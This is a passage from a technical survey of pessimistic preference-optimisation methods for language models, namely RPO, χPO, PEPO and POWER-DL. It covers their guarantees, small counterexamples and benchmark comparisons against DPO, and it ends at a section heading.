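For any given policy, the inner minimisation finds a reward that scores the policy low but still fits the labels reasonably well. Lowering the reward of a response that appears in many pairs contradicts many labels and so increases $\mathcal{L}(r)$, while doing the same for a response that appears in no pair leaves $\mathcal{L}(r)$ unchanged. A policy that relies on unfamiliar responses therefore receives a low value, and the outer maximisation avoids it. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the balance between a low reward and a good fit. The method measures a policy's reward relative to that of the baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because the labels contain information only about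 differences in reward.

Solving this problem directly would mean finding a new worst-case reward for every policy under consideration. The first step of the derivation is to swap the minimum and the maximum, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the solution of the ordinary KL-penalised objective, $\pi_r$, and its penalised value is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves a single minimisation:

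$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

The second step repeats the substitution that produced DPO, which writes the reward in terms of its own optimal policy. The normaliser cancels again, since

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

The reference probability in this expression does not depend on the reward, so it drops out of the minimisation. The likelihood term becomes the DPO loss, and the result is

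$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The new term is an SFT loss on responses from the baseline policy. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. DPO already computes the log-probabilities of these responses, so the new term adds no noticeable computation.

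Adjusting $\beta$ would not have the same effect as adding the SFT term. It changes how strongly each pair affects the DPO gradient, but the update still favours a larger gap between the two log-probabilities. In the earlier worked example, the DPO loss was 0.403 both when the log-probabilities were −115 and −112 and when they were −125 and −122. The SFT term distinguishes these cases because it is $10\,\eta\beta$ lower in the first.

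Two other papers from the same month proposed related objectives. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) regularises the fitted reward with the value of its best policy, using one sign for pessimism on fixed data and the opposite sign for optimism. Huang and colleagues also list *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) among the papers that propose pessimism through a DPO+SFT objective. DPO-COV later adopted the SFT term to protect against overoptimisation.

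### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes that the class $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward and that all rewards in the class lie between 0 and $R$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta=1/\sqrt{n}$ and choose an $\eta$ that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that solves the original max-min problem then satisfies

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(C_{\mathcal{R}}^2+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

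where $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number of the reward class. The second term is the cost of including a KL penalty.

The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ compares errors on two sets of responses. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r$ be the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference according to $r$. Then

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi_c)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_c,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')^2\big]}},$$

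or zero if this is negative. The coefficient is large when some candidate reward is nearly right on the data but badly underrates the comparison policy. The formula involves only the comparison policy and the baseline, which the developer chooses in advance. It does not depend on the other policies that training might return, so the theorem has single-policy coverage.

If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and the baseline is that same policy, $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is at most the square root of the coefficient $C$ from the previous section. For the policy that answers only in verse, with $C=100$, $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is at most 10, so the factor in the bound, $1+C_{\mathcal{R}}^2$, can reach 101. If $\eta$ were tuned to this comparison policy, the same proof would give a factor of $2C_{\mathcal{R}}$, which is at most 20. As with the penalty strength in the previous section,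 the factor is larger because $\eta$ is chosen without knowing the coverage.

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, but most of this comes from a loose step in the proof. The slope of the logistic curve is $\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, and Liu and colleagues bound each term in this product by its own smallest value, although the two terms can't both be small at the same point. Using the exact minimum slope gives the multiplier from the previous section, which is only 150 for the same range and still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent.

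The data must also cover the baseline policy, which Barla and colleagues see as a practical obstacle when outside models wrote the responses. Using the preferred responses as the baseline largely avoids this problem. The SFT term needs only samples from the baseline, which are already in the data set. A response can be preferred only if it is one of the two in the pair, so it is preferred at most twice as often as the data-generating policy produces it. The data must still cover the comparison policy, as is usual.

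Liu and colleagues extend the bound to prompts from a different distribution. Regret against the best possible policy then grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its old one. As evidence that this ratio is moderate for their benchmarks, they reduced the prompts' numerical representations from 1,536 dimensions to two and plotted the benchmark prompts with the training prompts. Overlap in two dimensions is weak evidence, because some prompts could still be common in the benchmark and almost absent from training.

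The most demanding condition is the one needed to swap the max and the min. The theorem covers the max-min problem, but developers train on the min-max problem, which in general has a different solution. Under Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem, the two problems have the same value if the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the reward, and the reward class is compact. Concavity in the policy always holds. Convexity in the reward holds if the class $\mathcal{R}$ is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Liu and colleagues allow a slightly weaker condition. The KL penalty then ensures that there is only one best policy, so both problems have the same solution.

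Linear rewards with fixed features form a convex class, but the implicit rewards of language models may not. Averaging two implicit rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the two policies' response probabilities and rescaling, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the result. Huang and colleagues conclude that the convexity condition does not hold for language models in practice.

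### Experiments with 7-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models, following the published recipes of two Zephyr chat models whose developers had used DPO. One series starts from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and uses UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. The other starts from a fine-tuned Gemma-7B and uses the much smaller Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. Within each series, DPO and RPO used the same $\beta$, learning rate and batch size. The researchers used held-out data to choose $\eta=0.005$ for both series.

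They first tracked the log-probability of the preferred responses during training. It fell steadily under DPO, which they attribute to overoptimisation, and stayed notably higher under RPO. The SFT term directly raises this log-probability, so the difference was expected and doesn't show whether RPO produces better answers.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers to prompts from the test split of each data set. After the researchers removed unusable verdicts, 150 comparisons remained per series. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in the Mistral series and 54% in the Gemma series. If every comparison has a winner, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither lead is clearly distinguishable from chance.

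They also used two public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The benchmark reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically corrected for response length.

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
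| Win rate over the SFT model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO is ahead in every row, but the margins vary widely. In the Gemma series, its lead in raw win rate is about one question out of 805. In the Mistral series, its raw lead of 3.7 points shrinks to 2.1 after the length correction, which suggests that part of that lead came from longer answers.

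A further experiment tested the Gemma series on mathematics, science questions and coding. The SFT term was averaged over the tokens of each response so that long responses did not dominate it. RPO solved 49.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 45.3% for DPO. In the ARC science benchmark, RPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on the easier questions and 0.2 points lower on the harder ones. The two methods tied on the basic version of the MBPP coding benchmark.

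These results suggest that the SFT term is a mildly useful addition to DPO that takes little extra compute. They test the theory less directly, because Liu and colleagues compare finished models. A stronger test would be to continue training well past the point where DPO's true quality peaks, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models, and check whether RPO delays or prevents the decline.

### A counterexample with four responses

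Huang and colleagues constructed a small problem on which DPO fails, and they prove that DPO+SFT fails on it too. The problem has one prompt and four responses, $a_0$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of $1/2$, $1/(2n)$, $1/(2n)$ and $(n-2)/(2n)$ respectively, where $n$ is also the number of preference pairs. The reward class contains two functions, which both give 0.5 to the safe response $a_0$ and 0 to the filler response $a_3$. The true reward gives 1 to $a_1$ and 0 to $a_2$, and the mistaken reward reverses these values.

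Only pairs that contain $a_1$ or $a_2$ can show which reward is right. The chance that none of the $n$ pairs contains either is $(1-1/n)^{2n}$, which is 12% for $n=10$ and approaches 13.5% as $n$ grows. Both rewards then fit the labels equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. Even if training chose between them at random, it would choose the wrong one in 6% of data sets when $n=10$, which is too often for a guarantee with $\delta=0.05$.

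No method can be expected to find $a_1$ in such a data set, but a method should still do about as well as always giving the safe response. That response makes up half of the reference policy's output and has a coverage coefficient of only 2. The table gives the policies for $n=10$ and $\beta=0.1$. Its last column, used below, shows the policy that is optimal for the average of the two rewards.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO with mistaken reward | Policy for average reward |
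|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ (safe) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 83.0% |
| $a_1$ (good) | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 8.3% |
| $a_2$ (bad) | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 8.3% |
| $a_3$ (filler) | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Regret against $a_0$ | 0.20 | | | 0.468 | 0.002 |

DPO puts almost all of its probability on the bad response. Its regret is more than twice that of the reference policy, so the developer would have done better not to train. Both responses that the labellers saw have become less likely. Huang and colleagues point out that several other research groups have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

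A larger $\beta$ lowers the regret in this example, but at $n=10$ even the best value, about 0.55, leaves it at 0.165. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every $\beta$ with a more elaborate construction. Their method, χPO, achieves low regret against the safe response using the same mistaken reward.

Adding the SFT term does not help. The two candidate policies, one for each reward, differ only in that the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are swapped. The reference policy produces $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often, so an SFT loss on its responses is the same for both policies. If the loss instead uses the preferred responses in the data, these are all $a_0$ or $a_3$, to which both policies assign the same probabilities. The two policies therefore tie on the combined objective for every value of $\eta$, as they did on the DPO loss.

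### How much depends on convexity

Making the reward class convex changes the outcome completely. Suppose the class also contains every weighted average of the two rewards, with weight $\lambda$ on the true one. Such a reward gives $\lambda$ to $a_1$ and $1-\lambda$ to $a_2$, and it fits the labels as well as the original two. Plain DPO still has no reason to prefer one weight to another. The SFT term does, because it now favours the reward with the smallest normaliser. For $n=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the part of the normaliser that depends on $\lambda$ is

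$$0.05\,\big(e^{10\lambda}+e^{10(1-\lambda)}\big),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=1/2$. The resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time, and its regret is only 0.002. Any positive $\eta$ is enough to break the tie.

The original max-min problem would have led to this policy even without the extra rewards. A policy's worst case over two equally plausible rewards is also its worst case over all their averages, so adding those averages doesn't affect the solution when the policy is chosen before the reward. In this example, the best penalised value a policy can guarantee under both rewards is 0.45, while swapping the max and min gives 0.71. Pessimism therefore works here, and the failure comes from the swap, which was made to get a simple training loss.

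Defenders of the SFT term can reply that a class of two policies is a poor model of a network with billions of weights. The example does not require full convexity, only an available policy close to the compromise in the last column, and a large language model may well be flexible enough to contain one. This is plausible, but it relies on unproved assumptions about what the network can represent and what gradient descent will find. The benchmark gains don't settle the question either, because an SFT term could improve answers for reasons unrelated to pessimism, such as extra imitation of good text.

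The guarantee requires convexity only when the SFT term is used pessimistically. Huang and colleagues note that the optimistic version, which reverses the term's sign and collects new preferences during training, has a guarantee for general policy classes. For a fixed data set and an ordinary language model, the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives a reason to try the SFT term, but it does not guarantee the performance of the trained policy.

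## Stronger penalties and ensembles against overoptimisation

DPO+SFT loses its guarantee for language models at the proof step that swaps the policy and the worst-case reward. Huang and colleagues avoid that step in χPO, which puts a stronger penalty on the policy itself. Their proof assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. When other models generated them, a developer can use PEPO, which trains several policies and samples responses on which they agree. Another option is POWER-DL, which drops the reference policy from the loss and discounts labels on rarely compared responses.

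### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and reference policies, which is too slow to offset the possible error in a policy's learned value. χPO therefore adds the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\right]=\tfrac12\big(C(\pi)-1\big).$$

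The χ² divergence equals the coverage coefficient up to constants, so penalising it is a form of pessimism. The full objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences.

The rest of the derivation follows DPO. For a single prompt, differentiate the objective with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$, using a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum,

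$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The $z$ comes from the χ² term and the $\log z$ from the KL term. The multiplier cancels, as the normaliser did in DPO, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\right]\right)\right].$$

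Clipping keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. Without it, the $z$ term could produce implausibly large implicit rewards. A pair whose margin passes either limit has no further effect on training.

The KL term remains because, under a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give zero probability to a response that the reference policy produces. The formula above then no longer recovers that response's reward from the policy, so the substitution fails. Even a small KL term prevents this, since $\log z$ falls to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for $\phi(z)=z+\gamma\log z$ with any $\gamma\in(0,1]$.

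The χ² term also limits how much more likely a response can become. Probabilities sum to one, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and $\phi$ is at most 1 for that response. If rewards span a range of $R$, $\phi$ is at most $1+R/\beta$ for every other response. The logarithm is positive for ratios above 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $1+R/\beta$. The same argument gives a limit of $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 11 with the χ² term and about 22,000 with the KL penalty.

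In the earlier example, where the reward model overrated verse by 0.5, the combined penalty lets the share of verse rise from 1% to only 4.4%, compared with 60% under the KL penalty alone. The share would be the same if verse really were better by 0.5, and χPO would then miss most of the available improvement. A smaller $\beta$ would recover more of it but protect less against errors.

In the worked DPO example, the preferred response had to gain 5 nats to raise its implicit reward by 0.5. With the new function it needs to gain only 1.5 nats, so χPO can fit the same label while moving the policy less.

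### The guarantee for χPO

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The class of candidate policies must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty. Differences in implicit reward must not exceed some number $V$, which clipping helps to control. For a finite class $\Pi$, define

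$$\varepsilon = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, every comparison policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\;\varepsilon\;+\;\beta\,C(\pi_c)\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for a penalty of $\beta C(\pi)$. Huang and colleagues call the second term bias and the third overoptimisation error. As before, the best $\beta$ makes the whole bound proportional to $\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\,\varepsilon$, but this $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the comparison policy. For a policy class built from a class of reward models, they show that a single $\beta$ achieves this rate against all comparison policies at once, but they know of no way to find that value from data.

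Unlike the theorem for DPO+SFT, this one does not require a convex class. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ defines an implicit reward, $\beta\,\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and is automatically the best possible policy for that reward under the combined penalty. Converting to a simple loss therefore preserves pessimism even when the class is not convex.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. With a reward range of 1, $V=2$, 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.47, nearly half the reward range.

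The four-response problem, on which DPO and DPO+SFT fail, shows the penalty's effect. The table uses $n=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and the mistaken reward, which swaps the good and bad responses. For χPO, we solve the optimality condition above for each ratio and adjust $\lambda$ until the probabilities sum to one.

| Response | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (true reward 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
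| Good (true reward 1) | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad (true reward 0) | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Filler (true reward 0) | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Regret against the safe response | 0.20 | 0.468 | 0.136 |

χPO still gives the bad response five times as often as the reference policy does, because the learned reward ranks it highest. Unlike DPO, it also makes the safe response more common, and the net result is better than no training. If each method uses its best $\beta$, the difference at $n=10$ is modest, with a regret of about 0.13 for χPO and 0.165 for DPO. At $n=1{,}000$, the corresponding figures are about 0.003 and 0.03.

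### Longer training on a summarisation task

Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a data set for training models to summarise posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. To provoke overoptimisation, they trained for up to four epochs (passes through the data) and also tried a $\beta$ ten times smaller than usual. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

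| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The methods are indistinguishable in the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO. DPO then deteriorates with longer training and collapses at the smaller $\beta$, while χPO stays above 50% in all but one setting. χPO still overoptimises somewhat, as its win rate at $\beta=0.05$ falls by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. Its advantage here is that it tolerates poor settings, so a developer who tunes DPO well and stops training early would gain little by switching.

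Training in this experiment continues past the point where DPO declines, a test that was missing for DPO+SFT. χPO also kept the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy much lower for the same $\beta$. However, the model was small and the task was narrow.

### When other models wrote the responses

χPO judges whether a response is well covered by its probability under the reference policy. If another model wrote the data, that probability can be misleading in both directions. A response that the reference policy often produces may never appear in a pair, and a response that it rarely produces may appear in most of them.

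Barla and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three responses whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The second response makes up 93% of the data. When the reference policy has the same distribution as the data, χPO outperforms DPO. They then keep the same data but change the reference policy so that it gives the second response 0.025% of the time and the third 99.95%. χPO now fails because it treats the second response as the least certain, even though that response makes up most of the data.

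More data would not solve this. Even if χPO had learned the average rewards exactly, its optimal policy at the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.001 would give the best response only 12% of the time. DPO instead fails because it relies on inaccurate rewards for the two poorly covered responses.

Evidence from language models also supports this. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) tested χPO on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, using two sets of prompts, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. For each set, they trained one model on existing responses from other models and another on the starting model's own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, including those for the methods discussed below.

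| | HelpSteer2, other models' responses | UltraFeedback, other models' responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
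| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO is well behind DPO on other models' responses and roughly level with it on the model's own. This fits the assumption in the proof, although the two kinds of run also used different starting models. Even the runs on a model's own responses depart from the theorem. Rashidinejad and Tian generated five or ten responses per prompt and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, so the pairs were not ordinary samples from the reference policy.

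In the same results, DPO+SFT beats DPO in only one of the four columns, so its small gains in the experiments of Liu and colleagues may depend on the model and settings.

### Sampling what several models agree on

Barla and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland developed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), which estimates uncertainty without using information about the source of the data. A developer divides the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The policies should agree where the data are plentiful. Where the data are sparse, chance affects each subset differently, so a response that gets too high a probability from one policy is likely to get a lower probability from another.

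Each policy $\pi_\ell$ minimises the DPO loss with a small positive number added to the margin. The addition makes the policy infer a smaller reward difference from the same labels. PEPO then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability for each response:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\min_\ell\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{y'}\min_\ell\,\pi_\ell(y'\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}}.$$

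The factor containing $\zeta_\ell$ puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common level. It uses responses to the same prompt in the other subsets, so it equals 1 for a prompt outside the training data.

For example, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. The minima are 60%, 10% and 10%, which add up to 80%. Dividing by that sum gives 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The response on which the policies agree becomes more likely, and the two on which they disagree become less likely than the 20% each would get by averaging the policies.

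A language model has too many possible responses for the sum in the denominator to be computed, but rejection sampling does not need it. With the $\zeta$ factors equal to 1, the procedure draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example it accepts 80% of draws, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average. In general, the expected number of attempts is one divided by the sum of the minima, so sampling is slow when the policies disagree.

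#### The theorem and the number of models

The proof covers finite sets of prompts $\mathcal{X}$ and responses $\mathcal{A}$, with a separate adjustable probability for each prompt-response combination. A policy can therefore reproduce the observed win rate of any pair in its subset. The addition to the margin lowers that rate to the number of wins divided by two more than the number of comparisons. The estimate from any one subset may still be too high, but the probability that none of the $L$ estimates falls below the true rate is at most $e^{-2L/7}$, so enough subsets ensure pessimism for every pair at once.

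The theorem requires $L=\tfrac72\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)$, rounded up. Let $J_\beta$ be the true value minus the usual KL penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of $R$,

$$J_\beta(\pi_c)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{out}})\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{data}}(\pi_c)\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{data}}$ has the data-generating policy in its denominator. The developer gets a rate that grows with the square root of this coefficient without needing to know the coefficient or the policy. Barla and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks as $1/(\beta n)$, which is better when $\beta$ is large and the data cover every response of the comparison policy well.

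The theorem requires far more policies than the two to four used in the experiments on language models. For one prompt with four responses and $\delta=0.05$, it requires 21 policies. With 1,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, it requires 67, and the factor $|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2$ is 10 million. With three policies, the bound on the chance that all of them overrate a given pair is 42%.

As more policies are added, each one learns from less data. According to the analysis, the ensemble should therefore have the fewest policies that ensure pessimism. In the experiments, three policies were enough to stabilise the Llama model. The 7-billion-parameter models needed only two, and their results got worse when more were added.

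#### The cost of sampling and the token-level shortcut

Training several policies takes about as much total training as one, because each policy is trained on only its own share of the data. The policies also share a frozen language model and differ only in low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that amount to roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the model. With four policies on four processors, the time per epoch for the Llama model fell from 3.6 hours to 0.9.

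The heavy computation happens when the model answers prompts. As training continued, the policies agreed less on complete responses, and the acceptance probability approached zero. The sampler then repeatedly reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and answering and scoring the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. Barla and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with a token-level version. At each step, it takes, for every possible next token, the lowest probability that any policy gives it, then rescales these values to sum to one. This version takes about 1.25 hours for the same evaluation.

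The token-level shortcut weakens the guarantee. Barla and colleagues bound its regret by an error term, but they do not show how quickly this term shrinks as the data grow. Their proof also assumes that the token-by-token policy exactly solves a problem about complete responses. It generally does not, because rescaling at each step hides any later disagreement.

Suppose two policies each start with token A or token B half the time. After A, both always continue the same way. After B, one policy chooses the first of two continuations 90% of the time, and the other chooses the second 90% of the time. Taking minima over complete responses gives 50% for the response that starts with A and 5% for each of the two that start with B. After rescaling, PEPO starts with B only 17% of the time. The token-level version still starts with B half the time, because the policies agree on the first token and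 it cannot lower that token's probability based on later disagreement.

#### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared each one with its own starting point, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO, token-level | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
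| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's leads over χPO of 5.4 and 4.4 points are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone. However, each method was trained only once, and results could vary substantially between runs. The win rates are also not corrected for length. Because the best epoch was chosen on the benchmark itself, the comparison leaves out the harm that training too long does to the other methods, which is where PEPO should help most. In a separate comparison across epochs, DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once the ensemble was large enough.

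It is less clear that pessimism explains the gain. In the comparison of sampling methods, the highest win rate came from a variant that replaces the minimum with the average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations. The proof for this variant requires subtracting $\sqrt{L-1}$ standard deviations for $L$ policies, or about 1.4 for three. Since the variant that did best barely differs from the plain average, some of the benefit may come from averaging several models.

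PEPO also produces a set of policies and a sampling rule instead of a single model. Barla and colleagues consider it suitable for the last stage of training, but not for an earlier stage that must pass a model to the next.

### Unlucky labels in both directions

Overoptimisation usually refers to bad responses that look good. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking, and call it Type II when a good response looks bad because of a few unlucky labels. If the reference policy often gave that good response, training makes the model worse.

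They construct a small problem for each error, with three responses and a policy class in which no response can be more than $e$ times as likely as another. In the Type I problem, good responses dominate the data, but a single unlucky label favours a bad one. DPO and χPO (for $\beta$ up to 1/3) lose more than 0.15 in true reward compared with the best policy in the class. In the Type II problem, the reference policy is already the best in the class, but the data rarely include its best response. DPO, DPO+SFT and χPO (for $\beta$ up to 1) lose more than 0.1. Each failure occurs with probability at least 10%, however many pairs the data contain. These results do not contradict the theorem for χPO, because the reference policy did not generate the data.

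Their defence against Type I errors is POWER, which uses the same max-min problem as DPO+SFT but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses, and the weights $w(y)$ determine how much each response counts. For a given reward, the best policy satisfies $r=\beta\,(w\log\pi+w)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the likelihood, as in DPO, and setting each weight to $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, gives the loss

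$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\Big[\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}+\frac1{|y_w|}-\frac1{|y_l|}\Big]\right)\right]-\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

The second part is an SFT term averaged over tokens. The loss does not include the reference policy, although training starts from it. In the Type I problem, POWER finds the best policy in the class if $\eta$ exceeds about $4.7/(n-4.7)$, because the SFT term gives little weight to a response that won only once.

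The regret bound for POWER has the same form as the one for DPO+SFT, except that the comparison policy's weighted entropy replaces its KL divergence from the reference policy. The bound therefore remains useful for comparison with a well-covered policy, even one far from the reference policy. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, ordinary entropy can reach about 12,000 nats, while entropy weighted by $1/|y|$ can reach only about 19 nats.

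Rashidinejad and Tian say the guarantee holds for general function classes. As with DPO+SFT, however, it applies to the max-min problem, while the loss above depends on the swap, so the objection about convexity may also apply to POWER.

#### Dynamic labels

POWER fails on the Type II problem, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels to make POWER-DL. Ordinary training on a pair with one label pushes the model's probability of the observed preference towards a target of 1. With dynamic labels, the target starts at 1 and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the model's current prediction after every update. Once the target equals the prediction, the pair has no further effect on training.

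The result depends on whether the prediction or the target moves faster. In the simplified equations that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, the prediction moves at a rate proportional to the learning rate times the pair's share of the data, and the target moves at a rate proportional to $\gamma$. Suppose one response wins 90% of its comparisons with another and the model's prediction starts at 50%. If the first rate constant is 100 times the second, the prediction ends at 88%, close to the data. If it is 100 times smaller, the prediction ends at 50.1%, almost where it started.

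Their theorem makes this precise for a model with a separate parameter for each response and for updates that affect one pair at a time. A real preference data set usually contains each pair only once, so all pairs make up the same share of the data. A language model must then separate familiar from unfamiliar cases by generalising across similar pairs, which the theorem does not cover. Dynamic labels preserve the starting model's mistakes where data are scarce, so the best $\gamma$ depends on how good that model is.

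#### How much of the gain comes from the theory

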